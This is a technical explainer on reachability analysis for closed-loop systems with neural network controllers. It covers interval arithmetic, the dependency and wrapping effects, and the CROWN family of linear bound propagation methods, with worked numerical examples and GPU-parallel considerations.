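# Reachability analysis of neural network controllers: GPU-parallel methods and linear bound propagation

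## Reachable sets and sound bounds

Reachability analysis takes a range of starting conditions and a rule for how a system changes, and computes a set that contains every condition the system could be in at a later time. Engineers use it mostly to prove safety. If the set for a drone stays clear of a wall for the next five seconds, no start within the given range can lead the drone to hit the wall in that time, and nobody has to test the starts one by one. The idea dates back at least to the early 1970s. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes forward analysis, which starts from a set of initial states and runs with time, from backward analysis, which starts from a target (often a set of unsafe states) and finds the states that lead there. "Reachable set" on its own means the forward kind.

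In such a system, one neural network may compute the controls, and another may model the physics where nobody can write down usable equations, as when a robot arm pushes an object across a table. Either way, the rule of motion then includes many nonlinear units. It is easy to run from a single starting state, but hard to make a claim that holds for every state in a continuous set.

### The closed loop

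The state x(t) is the list of numbers that describes the system at time step t, such as the position and velocity of a vehicle. A controller π reads the state and returns a control u(t) = π(x(t)), such as a thrust. The dynamics f, which control engineers also call the plant, turn the state and the control into the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

This is the closed-loop system. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a program that proves bounds on neural networks, shortens the right-hand side to g(x(t)), because each state determines the next once the controller is fixed. The tutorial allows f to be ordinary equations or a trained network. The techniques for bounding g are much the same in both cases, but when f is learned, a proof covers the learned model and applies to the physical machine only as far as the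 model matches it.

Real machines also move between time steps. In continuous time, the dynamics give the state's rate of change, dx/dτ = f(x(τ), u), but the controller still runs only once every δ seconds. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026), which introduces the GPU tool DiffReach, therefore holds the control constant from each update to the next, so that u = π(x(iδ)) between iδ and (i+1)δ. An analysis of such a system has to cover the whole interval, because a vehicle can clip an obstacle between two updates and be clear of it at both.

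*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) defines the reachable set R(t) at step t recursively. R(0) is the set X₀ of possible initial states, and R(t+1) is the set of all g(x) with x in R(t).

### Why exact sets are out of reach

Finding the reachable set looks solvable in the most favourable case, where f is linear and the network uses only ReLU units, which turn an input z into max(0, z). Each unit is either on (z is positive and passes through unchanged) or off (the output is zero). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is linear. If the initial set is a polyhedron, meaning a set with flat sides, it therefore splits into smaller polyhedra, one for each pattern that occurs, and the network maps each of them linearly. The image is a finite union of polyhedra, which a computer can list.

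*Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) gives an algorithm that computes the exact reachable set as a collection of polytopes. The number of polytopes grows rapidly because the network cuts every piece from one step again at the next. For long runs, the paper therefore largely drops the exact computation and replaces the collection after each step with its convex hull, a single polytope that contains all the pieces and also the gaps between them. More compact encodings reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which store the on/off choices as binary variables inside one set description. The size of that description grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs (units whose input can take either sign), summed over all time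 steps. The paper still replaces exact ReLUs with approximate ones to keep the description manageable.

Complexity theory suggests that a better encoding will not remove the problem. For a single pass through a ReLU network, deciding whether some input and its output satisfy given linear constraints is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that practical networks easily meet the conditions for this hardness. With an unlimited number of steps, the question becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this for a plant that does nothing, so that the next state is simply the network's output. They build a network that carries out one instruction of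 a two-counter machine, a simple computer with two whole-number registers that can run any program. Applying the network repeatedly runs the program, so deciding whether the system reaches the "stop" state is the halting problem. The proof works with a single starting state and a network that has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

That theorem matters less in practice because engineers usually ask about a fixed number of steps, and the linear ReLU case is then decidable, though it takes a lot of computation. For nonlinear plants, however, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) states that safety is undecidable even over a finite period, whatever the controller.

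### What an over-approximation can prove

Reachability tools can instead compute an over-approximation, which is a larger, simpler set S(t) that contains R(t). A method is sound if the sets it produces never leave out a reachable state. If S(0) contains R(0), a method that is sound for one step is sound for every later step, by induction. Suppose S(t) contains R(t), and the method guarantees that S(t+1) contains g(x) for every x in S(t). Then S(t+1) contains g(x) for every x in R(t), which is all of R(t+1).

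Let E be the set of unsafe states. If S(t) and E do not overlap, then R(t) and E do not overlap either, and the system is safe at step t. Similarly, if S(t) is entirely inside a goal region, every trajectory is in the goal region at that step. The converses do not always hold. For example, suppose the true positions fill the interval from 0.1 to 0.3, the computed interval runs from 0 to 0.5, and there is a wall at 0.4. The computed interval contains the wall, but no trajectory touches it. S(t) alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an overlap comes from a real danger or from loose bounds.

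Proving that a system is unsafe instead requires one actual starting state whose trajectory enters E. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe therefore begins by searching for counterexamples, following gradients from a large batch of candidate inputs, and computes bounds only if the search finds nothing. The result is verified, falsified, or, if the time limit expires before the verifier finds either kind of proof, inconclusive.

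A sound bound is more useful the tighter it is, that is, the less it exceeds the true reachable set. The set of all conceivable states is a sound over-approximation of any reachable set, but it is too loose to be useful. A bound that is sound in exact arithmetic may also fail to be sound on a computer, because computers round numbers. Rigorous interval software prevents this by rounding lower ends down and upper ends up. *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) presents a GPU toolbox that did not bound rounding errors at the time of publication, so its guarantee holds only for exact arithmetic. These errors are normally tiny compared with the slack in the bounds, but they still leave a gap in the proof.

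### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

The simplest set to compute with is a box, which gives each state variable its own interval. Interval arithmetic extends ordinary operations to intervals. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a+c, b+d], and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. To bound a complicated function, one writes it as a sequence of basic operations and replaces each with its interval version. The resulting interval is always sound but seldom the tightest possible. Finding the tightest interval requires the function's true minimum and maximum over the box, which Harapanahalli and colleagues note are not generally feasible to compute.

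A one-variable loop shows where the looseness comes from. Let the dynamics be x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), let the controller be u = −0.5x, and let x start anywhere in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic first bounds the control, u ∈ [−0.5, 0.5], and then the sum:

[−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5]

The true next state is x(t+1) = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the computed interval is three times too wide. Its upper end, 1.5, would require x = 1 and u = 0.5 together, but when x = 1 the control is −0.5. This is the dependency problem: replacing u with a range discards its dependence on x. The excess width compounds with each step. After ten steps the true interval is about ±0.001 and the computed one is about ±58, so the computed bounds keep growing even though the controller halves x at every step.

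Interval bounds are not always so loose. Harapanahalli and colleagues use x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ as a test function, with both variables in [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.22, 0.22], and the true range, found by evaluating the function at the corners of the box, is [−0.18, 0.22]. Feedback is an unusually bad case because a controller is meant to cancel part of the state's motion, and interval arithmetic loses that cancellation.

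In the toy loop, rewriting x − 0.5x as 0.5x makes the interval exact. No such simplification exists for a trained network, so the usual substitute is a linear relaxation, a pair of lines or planes in x that bound the network's output from below and above. At least the linear part of the control can then cancel against the state.

### Measuring tightness

Width is the length of a box along one state variable, in that variable's units. Volume is the product of the widths. Both are easy to compute, but volume becomes hard to interpret in high dimensions. For example, Shen and Chou test their tool on a swarm of six quadrotors with a 72-dimensional state, where a box 10 percent too wide along every axis would have roughly 950 times the correct volume. When they want a single number to train a network against, they use the logarithm of the sum of the widths over all variables and steps instead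 of the volume.

The size of a computed set also reflects both the real spread of the system and the error in the bound. Separating the two would require the true reachable set, which nobody can compute. Researchers commonly simulate the system from many random starting states instead, and compare the computed set with the region the samples occupy. Everett and colleagues divide the area of the computed set by the area of the smallest box around the sampled points and subtract one, so zero means the two areas are equal.

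This measure shows how much error the dependency problem adds with a real network in the loop. The test system is a double integrator, which has a position and a velocity and takes an acceleration as its control, and the controller is a small ReLU network. One method uses CROWN, the linear bounding technique central to much of this field, to find the range of possible controls, and then assumes that any control in that range could occur at any state. Its error is 654,556. Another method uses the same kind of linear bounds but keeps them as functions of the state while it bounds the next state. Its error is 1,590, and it takes slightly less computing time (0.017 seconds against 0.023). Keeping the dependence of the control on the state therefore reduces the error by a factor of about 400, though the result is still very loose because of other sources of error. The survey reports the same weakness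 in early tools, which often passed a network's output bounds to a separate reachability program and frequently had large over-approximation errors.

Sampling under-approximates the reachable set, because every sampled endpoint is a state the system can reach, but finitely many samples can miss the extremes. Suppose the worst outcome arises only near one corner of a 12-dimensional initial box. The part of the box within a tenth of its width from that corner, along every axis, makes up one trillionth of the volume, so 100,000 uniform samples will almost certainly miss it. The ratio of a sound bound to the sampled region can therefore overstate the bound's looseness but never understate it. Ratios computed with different numbers of samples are also hard to compare, and Shen and Chou use 100,000 samples in some experiments and 64 per initial set in others. Samples can expose a mistake in the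 method if one falls outside a computed set, but they cannot prove the method sound.

### What a GPU does well

A graphics processor (GPU) contains thousands of small arithmetic units and is fast when they all perform the same operation on different numbers at once, as in multiplying large matrices. Much of the chip sits idle when the work branches differently for each input or the data change size along the way.

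Batching is the basic way to exploit this. To bound 1,000 initial boxes, a program stacks them into one array with 1,000 rows and runs a single sequence of operations on the array. JAX, a numerical library for Python from Google DeepMind, automates most of it. Harapanahalli and colleagues explain that one JAX transformation compiles a function for the GPU, and another converts a function written for a single input into one that runs over many inputs in parallel. The verifier in the tutorial by Li and colleagues bounds tens of thousands of sub-boxes simultaneously.

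Some kinds of set suit a GPU better than others. A box is stored as two lists of n numbers at every step, whatever the network does. A union of polytopes fits badly because the number of pieces changes after every step. Polynomial descriptions of sets are an intermediate case. Shen and Chou point out that the number of terms in the classical versions grows combinatorially with the dimension and the order of the polynomial, which is tolerable on a CPU, and they restrict their own polynomials to a fixed shape to suit the GPU. Batching does not shorten a chain of time steps, because step 6 needs the set from step 5. When a tool works step by step, the parallelism is therefore within each step and across separate problems: different initial sets, pieces of one initial set, or alternative plans for a robot.

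Designing a reachability tool involves three choices that are easily confused. The first is how to represent a set, whether as a box, a linear function of the initial state plus an error interval, or something richer. The second is how to pass that set from one step to the next. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) observes that applying a ReLU network T times is the same as applying one network made of T copies end to end, so a tool can bound all T steps as one deep function. It can instead enclose the result after every step and start again from that enclosure, but this risks the wrapping effect, in which the bounds grow because tilted sets are repeatedly enclosed in boxes. The third choice is how to run the arithmetic, compiled or not, and one problem at a time or thousands together. "GPU-parallel" describes only how the arithmetic runs, while "CROWN" mainly describes how a bound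 keeps track of its inputs, so a single program can be both.

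## How CROWN bounds a single time step

CROWN takes a function built from simple operations and a box of inputs, and returns two linear functions of the input that bound the true function from below and above everywhere in the box. For reachability, the function is the closed-loop map g and the box is the current set of states, so the two linear functions enclose the next state. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to find how far an attacker could alter an image before a classifier might change its answer. This required a guaranteed bound on the classifier's outputs over all small alterations, but the calculation does not require the input to be an image.

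### Relaxing one ReLU

Linear layers need no approximation, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. The ReLUs between them do. The right pair of lines for a ReLU depends on the range [l, u] of its input z, which are its pre-activation bounds:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and both lines are 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output always equals z, and both lines are z.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line is u/(u−l) · (z − l) and the lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

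Only the unstable case introduces error. The upper line joins the ReLU's endpoints on the range, (l, 0) and (u, u), and is the lowest straight line that stays at or above the ReLU between them. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope between 0 and 1 keeps it at or below the ReLU. For a range of [−1, 1], the upper line is (z+1)/2, which equals 0.5 at z = 0, where the ReLU is 0.

Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is αl²/2 + (1−α)u²/2. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both lines the same slope, u/(u−l). On classifiers with four and seven layers of 1,024 units, choosing α this way let Zhang and colleagues certify image changes 19 to 26 percent larger than they could with Fast-Lin.

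### Working backward to the input

Suppose the output is a weighted sum of ReLUs, y = c₁ReLU(z₁) + … + cₙReLU(zₙ). To bound y from below, CROWN replaces each ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative, because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower one. The upper bound on y uses the opposite choices.

The result is linear in the z's, and each z is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN substitutes that function, sums the coefficients on each earlier unit, and uses their signs to replace the preceding layer of ReLUs in the same way. It repeats this until only the input x remains. Each replacement can only push a lower bound down or an upper bound up, so the final pair of functions is sound.

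The last step computes numerical bounds from the linear functions. Over a box, a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b reaches its minimum when each xᵢ is at the lower end of its range if aᵢ is positive and at the upper end if aᵢ is negative. The ends are swapped for the maximum, so neither bound requires an optimisation solver.

The absolute value function is a small enough network to do by hand, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Let x range over [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic puts each ReLU in [0, 1] and the sum in [0, 2]. In CROWN, both weights are positive, so the upper bound uses both upper lines:

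(x+1)/2 + (−x+1)/2 = 1

With lower slope 0, the lower bound is 0 + 0 = 0. CROWN therefore returns the exact range, [0, 1]. It avoids the dependency problem here by keeping x as a symbol until the end, so +x/2 and −x/2 cancel.

### Why every nonlinear layer needs its own pass

CROWN needs l and u for every ReLU before it can do any of this. In the first hidden layer, each z is a linear function of the input, so CROWN can compute its exact range over the box. In the second hidden layer, each z depends on the input through the first layer's ReLUs. CROWN treats each of these z's as the output of a shorter network, works backward from it to the input, and evaluates the resulting linear bounds over the box to get l and u. These determine the lines for the second layer's ReLUs, which CROWN uses to bound the third layer in the same way, and so on.

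The tightness of these inner bounds matters because a ReLU's upper line sits −ul/(u−l) above the function at z = 0. If loose bounds double both l and u, this gap also doubles and widens the computed range of every unit in later layers.

The repeated passes also account for most of the computation. In a network with m layers of n units each, taking a full layer's coefficients back across one layer means multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations. A pass that starts at layer k crosses k layers. Zhang and colleagues add up the passes for all layers and get a total on the order of m²n³ operations. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the work, which becomes a problem when a tool chains many time steps into one deep function.

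### Forward and backward propagation

Other methods can compute the inner bounds with less computation. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, the library that still does the bounding inside α,β-CROWN. Besides the backward method, it offers a forward method, which starts at the input and bounds each unit in turn with a lower and an upper linear function of x. A user can also mix methods, for example by bounding the inner layers with intervals or forward propagation and then running a single backward pass from the final output.

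The paper includes a small network that shows how the methods differ. Its inputs are x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3], and it computes:

a₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), a₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)

p₁ = 4a₁ − 2a₂, p₂ = 2a₁ + a₂

y = −2·ReLU(p₁) + ReLU(p₂)

The inputs to the first two ReLUs lie in [−5, 7] and [−10, 18]. Forward propagation bounds p₁ within [−36, 28], and p₂ is never negative. All lower slopes are 0. The backward pass then computes the lower bound on y as follows.

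The weight on ReLU(p₁) is −2, so that unit takes its upper line, 0.4375p₁ + 15.75. ReLU(p₂) is simply p₂. This gives y ≥ −0.875p₁ + p₂ − 31.5. Substituting the definitions of p₁ and p₂ turns the right-hand side into −1.5a₁ + 2.75a₂ − 31.5. Now a₁ has a negative coefficient and takes its upper line, 7/12 · (2x₁ + x₂ + 5), while a₂ has a positive one and takes its lower line, 0. The result is

y ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875

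and its minimum over the box, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, is −42. The table sets this beside the other methods and the true range, which one can find by checking the network's linear pieces.

| Method | Range of y | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−56, 32] | 88 |
| Forward propagation | [−56, 24.3] | 80.3 |
| Backward propagation | [−42, 24.3] | 66.3 |
| True range | [−33, 18.9] | 51.9 |

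Forward propagation gives a lower bound no tighter than the interval one because it must fix each unit's bounds before it reaches the layers that use them. It replaces a₁ with its upper line in p₁ and with 0 in p₂, although a₁ cannot have both values. Backward propagation first adds the coefficients of a₁, −3.5 through p₁ and +2 through p₂, and then relaxes a₁ once using the net coefficient of −1.5.

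The amount of computation each method needs depends on how many inputs, hidden units and outputs the network has. Forward propagation carries one coefficient per input for each unit, and a single sweep yields all the inner bounds. Backward propagation carries one row of coefficients per output, but fully backward bounds also require a row for every hidden unit. An image classifier has thousands of inputs and perhaps ten outputs, so Xu, Shi and colleagues favour intervals for the inner layers and a backward pass at the end. They suggest forward propagation for networks with few inputs and many outputs. A controller usually has few of both. With a four-dimensional state and 200 hidden units, a forward sweep carries four coefficients per bound, whereas the fully backward method must start from all 200 units. Forward bounds for the inner layers and a backward pass for the next state are therefore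 a sensible compromise, and this combination produced the −42 above.

### Putting the plant into the same calculation

A time step also includes the plant, whose equations may contain products, sines and other functions that do not occur in a ReLU network. auto_LiRPA handles these by representing the function as a computation graph, with one node for each elementary operation and arrows that carry results between nodes. Backward propagation requires only linear lower and upper bounds on each node's output over the range of its inputs. Li and colleagues' tool has such bounds for division, powers, exponentials, trigonometric functions, tanh and many other operations.

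For a product xy, the enclosing planes are called McCormick envelopes. Let x lie in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y]. Both x − lₓ and y − l_y are at least zero, so their product is too. Multiplying out (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives a lower plane:

xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y

The same argument with the other ends of the ranges gives a second lower plane and two upper ones:

xy ≥ u_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓu_y

xy ≤ l_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓl_y

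xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓu_y

Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower plane, and the same holds for the upper planes. The error of the first lower plane is (x − lₓ)(y − l_y), so it is zero along two edges of the box and largest at the corner opposite where those edges meet, where it equals the area of the box. Halving the ranges of both x and y reduces the maximum error to a quarter.

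Interval arithmetic bounded the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ by [−0.22, 0.22] for variables in [−0.1, 0.1]. Replacing the product with its first lower plane turns the expression into 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.02, which has a minimum of −0.18. The first upper plane gives a maximum of 0.22, so the two planes together give the exact range, [−0.18, 0.22]. The second lower plane is also valid, but it gives a lower bound of −0.26, which is looser than the interval result. Linear bounds are therefore not always tighter than intervals, and their tightness depends on which of the valid planes a program picks.

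For a sine, the choice of lines depends on how the curve bends. Between 0 and π it bends downward, so the secant (the straight line joining the two ends of the curve) lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Between −π and 0 the secant lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. On [0, 1], for example, the secant is 0.841x and the tangent at the midpoint is about 0.878x + 0.041. These lines are never more than 0.08 apart, while the sine varies by 0.84. If the range includes both bends, both bounds are tangents. Zhang and colleagues treat tanh, which has the same S shape around zero, in the same way. Their upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at a point on the right, which they find by binary search.

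Like ReLUs, these nodes need input ranges. If a plant multiplies the control by the cosine of an angle, CROWN needs ranges for both the control and the cosine before it can choose its planes, so each such node adds to the preliminary work.

A single graph helps because the state x feeds both the controller and the plant. Backward propagation processes each node only after all the nodes that use it have passed back their coefficients, which it then adds. At x, this sum combines the state's direct effect on the next state with its effect through the controller, so the two can cancel.

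The toy loop x(t+1) = x + u, with x in [−1, 1], shows this with ReLUs in the controller. Let the controller be u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x), which is a roundabout way of computing −0.5x. For the upper bound on the next state, ReLU(x) has a negative weight and takes its lower line, αx. ReLU(−x) has a positive weight and takes its upper line, (1−x)/2. The sum is

x − 0.5αx + 0.25(1 − x) = (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25

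The rule of Zhang and colleagues sets α to 1 here, which makes the maximum 0.5. By symmetry the lower bound is −0.5, so CROWN finds the exact interval [−0.5, 0.5] even though both ReLUs are unstable. Bounding the controller separately still gives [−1.5, 1.5].

A user of α,β-CROWN writes the controller and plant as one module in PyTorch, a standard Python library for neural networks, and specifies a box of current states. One example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues is a learned model of the form x + 0.1·NN(x), where NN is a small ReLU network. The program returns a box for the next state. It can also return the coefficients of the two linear functions, which are more informative than the box because they show how the next state depends on the current one. Shen and Chou use CROWN for the neural parts and a polynomial method for plants given by equations, rather than putting the whole step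 into one CROWN graph.

### α-CROWN: choosing better slopes

The lower slope α can take any value from 0 to 1, and no fixed choice is best. In the toy loop, slope 1 gives the exact answer and slope 0 gives [−1, 1]. The rule that minimises the area can also give a loose bound, as it does for |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 2]. The input of ReLU(x) ranges over [−1, 2], so its slope is 1. The input of ReLU(−x) ranges over [−2, 1], so its slope is 0. The lower bound on |x| is therefore the line x, which falls to −1, although interval arithmetic proves that |x| is at least 0. The bound is loose because the rule optimises each unit's line separately, without accounting for how the next layer combines them.

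*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes. The final bound is a differentiable function of all the slopes, so a program can compute its gradient, take a small step that tightens the bound, clip the slopes to between 0 and 1, and repeat. For |x| on [−1, 2], the lower function is (α₁ − α₂)x. If α₁ starts at 1 and α₂ at 0, the gradient steps lower α₁ and raise α₂. When the two are equal, the lower bound is 0, the exact minimum of |x|. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a sound bound, so the program can stop at any time.

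In the two-layer network, the initial lower bound on y was −42, and the true minimum is −33. Raising the slope for a₂ from 0 to about 0.08 improves the bound to −40.69, and no other slope does better while the inner bounds stay fixed. A linear program, which uses all the linear constraints on each ReLU at once and finds the exact optimum, also gives −40.69 with the same inner bounds. α-CROWN can tighten the bound further because the inner bounds also depend on slopes that it can tune. Tuning a separate slope for a₂ in the pass that bounds p₁ lowers the upper bound on p₁ from 28 to 24.5. This tightens the upper line for ReLU(p₁) and raises the lower bound on y to −36.75.

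This is the main reason Xu, Zhang and colleagues could replace linear programming, which had been the standard way to get tight bounds. A linear program has to fix the inner bounds in advance, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. Gradient steps can adjust the inner bounds too, although they may not reach the best slopes. They also run well on a GPU, where Xu, Zhang and colleagues report that they take one or two orders of magnitude less time than solving a linear program. However, the method takes much more computation than plain CROWN. The version in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) first bounds every layer with intervals and then updates the slopes T times, which takes T full backward passes.

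### α,β-CROWN: splitting the problem

Even the best slopes leave some error, because linear bounds cannot match an unstable ReLU exactly. Branch and bound reduces this error by splitting the problem into cases. For an unstable ReLU, one case covers the inputs that make z ≥ 0 and the other covers those that make z < 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. The program bounds both cases, sets aside any whose bounds prove the property, and splits the rest again. The worst bound among the cases holds for the whole problem.

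Verifiers of this kind are complete, meaning that with unlimited time they can prove or disprove any property. CROWN and α-CROWN alone are sound but incomplete. However, the number of cases a complete verifier of this kind must check can double with each split.

Bounds that take little compute make that growth more manageable, because a GPU can process hundreds of cases in one batch. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared their verifier with one that used linear programs and a similar rule for choosing splits. On the deepest of three image classifiers, theirs examined about four times as many cases (1,439 against 365 on average) but took 82 seconds instead of 2,855. The real difference in time is probably larger, since 54 percent of the slower verifier's runs hit the one-hour limit, against 1.6 percent of theirs.

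Once their method had made a split ReLU linear, it ignored the condition that defined the case. Suppose inputs x and y lie in [−1, 1] and the current case is x − y ≥ 0. Plain CROWN bounds 2y − x by 3, its value at y = 1 and x = −1, but that point violates the condition. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) restores the condition with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since x − y is never negative in this case, adding β(x − y) never lowers the expression, so an upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on 2y − x. With β = 1 the sum is y, which is at most 1, so the bound drops from 3 to 1.

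In a network, the multipliers enter the backward pass as extra coefficients at the split units, and the program optimises them together with the slopes by gradient. Any non-negative β gives a sound bound. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound with these multipliers ran up to three orders of magnitude faster than versions based on linear programs. With the multipliers, the program also detects many cases that contain no inputs because their conditions conflict. Earlier, Xu, Zhang and colleagues occasionally had to call a linear program to find these cases, because otherwise their search could end undecided even after splitting every ReLU.

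Plants need a further extension, because a sine split at zero is still nonlinear on both sides. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduce GenBaB, which splits at the point that leaves the least total area between the upper and lower lines on the two pieces. They compute these points in advance and store them in a table. On a network with four layers of 100 sine units, GenBaB raised the share of test cases verified from 4 to 60 percent. It also handles products and can split either factor.

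For control problems, Li and colleagues mostly split the box of input states instead of individual units. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This growth rules out input splitting for most images, but it is often acceptable for a state with a few variables. Smaller boxes tighten every relaxation at once, including those for sines and products.

The current α,β-CROWN combines all these methods. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), it also includes GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, which tighten the bounds by adding linear constraints called cutting planes. For smaller networks it can use a mixed-integer solver, which represents each ReLU's on/off state exactly. A user who only wants a box for the next state rarely needs all of this. By default the program refines its bounds for up to 360 seconds, but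 limiting it to one iteration skips branch and bound and returns the plain CROWN bound almost immediately.

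## Where looseness enters over many time steps

CROWN can bound a single time step tightly, but a safety proof usually has to cover dozens or hundreds of steps, and a bound that is nearly exact after one step can be too loose to be useful after fifty. How quickly the bound loosens depends largely on what a tool passes from each step to the next.

### Three ways to carry a set forward

The simplest method reduces the result of each step to a box and starts the next step from that box. *OVERT* (2021), which describes a verifier for neural controllers, calls this the concrete approach. Each step takes about the same time and memory, however long the run is. But a box stores only a separate range for each variable. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, point out that restarting from boxes discards the relations between state variables and between states at different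 times. For example, if every car that has drifted left is steering right, the box still includes cars that have drifted left and are steering left.

A tool can instead carry an affine enclosure, which writes the current state as a linear function of the initial state plus an interval:

x(t) = c + A·x(0) + r, where r lies in the interval I

The matrix A describes how the state variables change together as the initial state varies, and the remainder I contains every error that the linear part does not track. DiffReach represents sets in this form. For n state variables, A has about n² entries at every step, so the memory needed for a set does not grow with the number of steps.

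Joint propagation, which *OVERT* calls the symbolic approach, treats the first t steps as one function of the initial state. The function's computation graph contains t copies of the controller and the plant, and CROWN's backward pass runs through all of them to x(0). The method never has to enclose the states at an intermediate step in a simpler shape. But the graph grows with every step, and *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) identifies scalability as the key difficulty.

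The first two methods are both stepwise, finishing one step before starting the next, but they differ greatly in what information they carry forward.

### The wrapping effect

A system that only rotates shows what restarting from boxes can cost. Let the state be a point in the plane, and let each step turn it by 45 degrees about the origin:

x₁(t+1) = (x₁(t) − x₂(t))/√2

x₂(t+1) = (x₁(t) + x₂(t))/√2

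There is no network here and nothing nonlinear, so CROWN needs no relaxation and returns the smallest possible box for each step.

Both variables start between −1 and 1. After one step, the true set is the same square rotated by 45°, and its corners reach √2 (about 1.41) along each axis. The smallest box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square and has twice the area, so half of the box contains no reachable states. The next step rotates the whole box, and the new box reaches 2 along each axis. The sides keep growing by a factor of √2 per step. After eight steps, every point has made a full turn and is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the true set and has 256 times its area.

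This is the wrapping effect. Tighter bounds on the individual steps would not prevent it, because every box in the example is already the tightest one around the set it encloses.

An affine enclosure stays exact. Each step multiplies A by another 45-degree rotation, and the product of eight such rotations is the identity matrix, so the enclosure after eight steps is x(8) = x(0) with no remainder. A tool may still compute a box from the enclosure at any step to check for overlap with an obstacle, but it does not use that box to compute the next step. Joint propagation is also exact here, because the composition of eight linear steps is linear.

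Stepwise methods can also reduce wrapping by using a shape with more sides than a box. A polygon whose sides may lie at any multiple of 45 degrees would be exact in this example, because it can represent the tilted square. A turn of 30 degrees would cause wrapping again, because the sides would no longer match the rotation. Everett and colleagues tested polygons with up to 35 sides on a two-variable system. Adding sides made the sets tighter, and the computing time grew in proportion to the number of sides. They note that choosing the directions of the sides well would help further.

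Wrapping probably also explains some recent benchmark results. Akinwande and colleagues compare their verifier, CLIPPER, which reports every reachable set as a box, with CORA, an established reachability toolbox that uses zonotopes. A zonotope is a flat-sided set, symmetric about its centre, that can tilt with the motion. CLIPPER was faster on most of the problems it solved, but CORA was faster on a unicycle problem (13 seconds against 79) and two navigation problems (265 seconds against 865, and 7 against 106). In all three, the set of states rotates as the vehicle's heading turns. The paper gives wrapping as the likely reason, since CLIPPER has to split the problem further to make up for its looser sets.

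### Choosing a relaxation too early

Rotation involves no relaxation, so it cannot show a difference between an affine enclosure and joint propagation, but a two-step example with one ReLU can. The initial state is a number x in [−1, 1]. The first step produces the pair (x, a), where a = ReLU(x), and the second maps it to (a, a − x). Since ReLU(x) − x equals ReLU(−x), the exact range of each output is [0, 1], and the two widths add up to 2.

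| Method | Range of a | Range of a − x | Sum of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted boxes | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | 4 |
| Affine enclosure, parallel lines | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | 3 |
| Joint CROWN, lower slope 0 for both outputs | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | 3 |
| Joint CROWN, a slope for each output | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 2 |

Restarting from a box gives the exact range of a but discards how a depends on x. The second step must therefore allow a = 1 together with x = −1, which gives a − x = 2, even though a is 0 whenever x is negative.

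The affine enclosure is a single linear function plus an interval, so the lines above and below the ReLU must be parallel. With slope 1/2, the upper line is x/2 + 1/2 and the lower line is x/2, which gives a = x/2 + r with r in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting x gives −x/2 + r, and because the x terms partly cancel, the width of the second output falls from 3 to 1.5. The width of the first output rises from 1 to 1.5, because the lower line drops to −0.5 at x = −1 while the ReLU never goes below 0. An affine enclosure can therefore be looser than a box on some variables even when it is tighter overall. Both sets are sound, so a tool that computed both could keep the smaller range for each output and reduce the total width to 2.5.

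Among common slopes, 1/2 gives the smallest total width for a and a − x, which is 3. With slope 0, r covers all of [0, 1] and the enclosure is no better than the box, with width 1 for a and 3 for a − x. With slope 1, a has width 3 and a − x has width 1.

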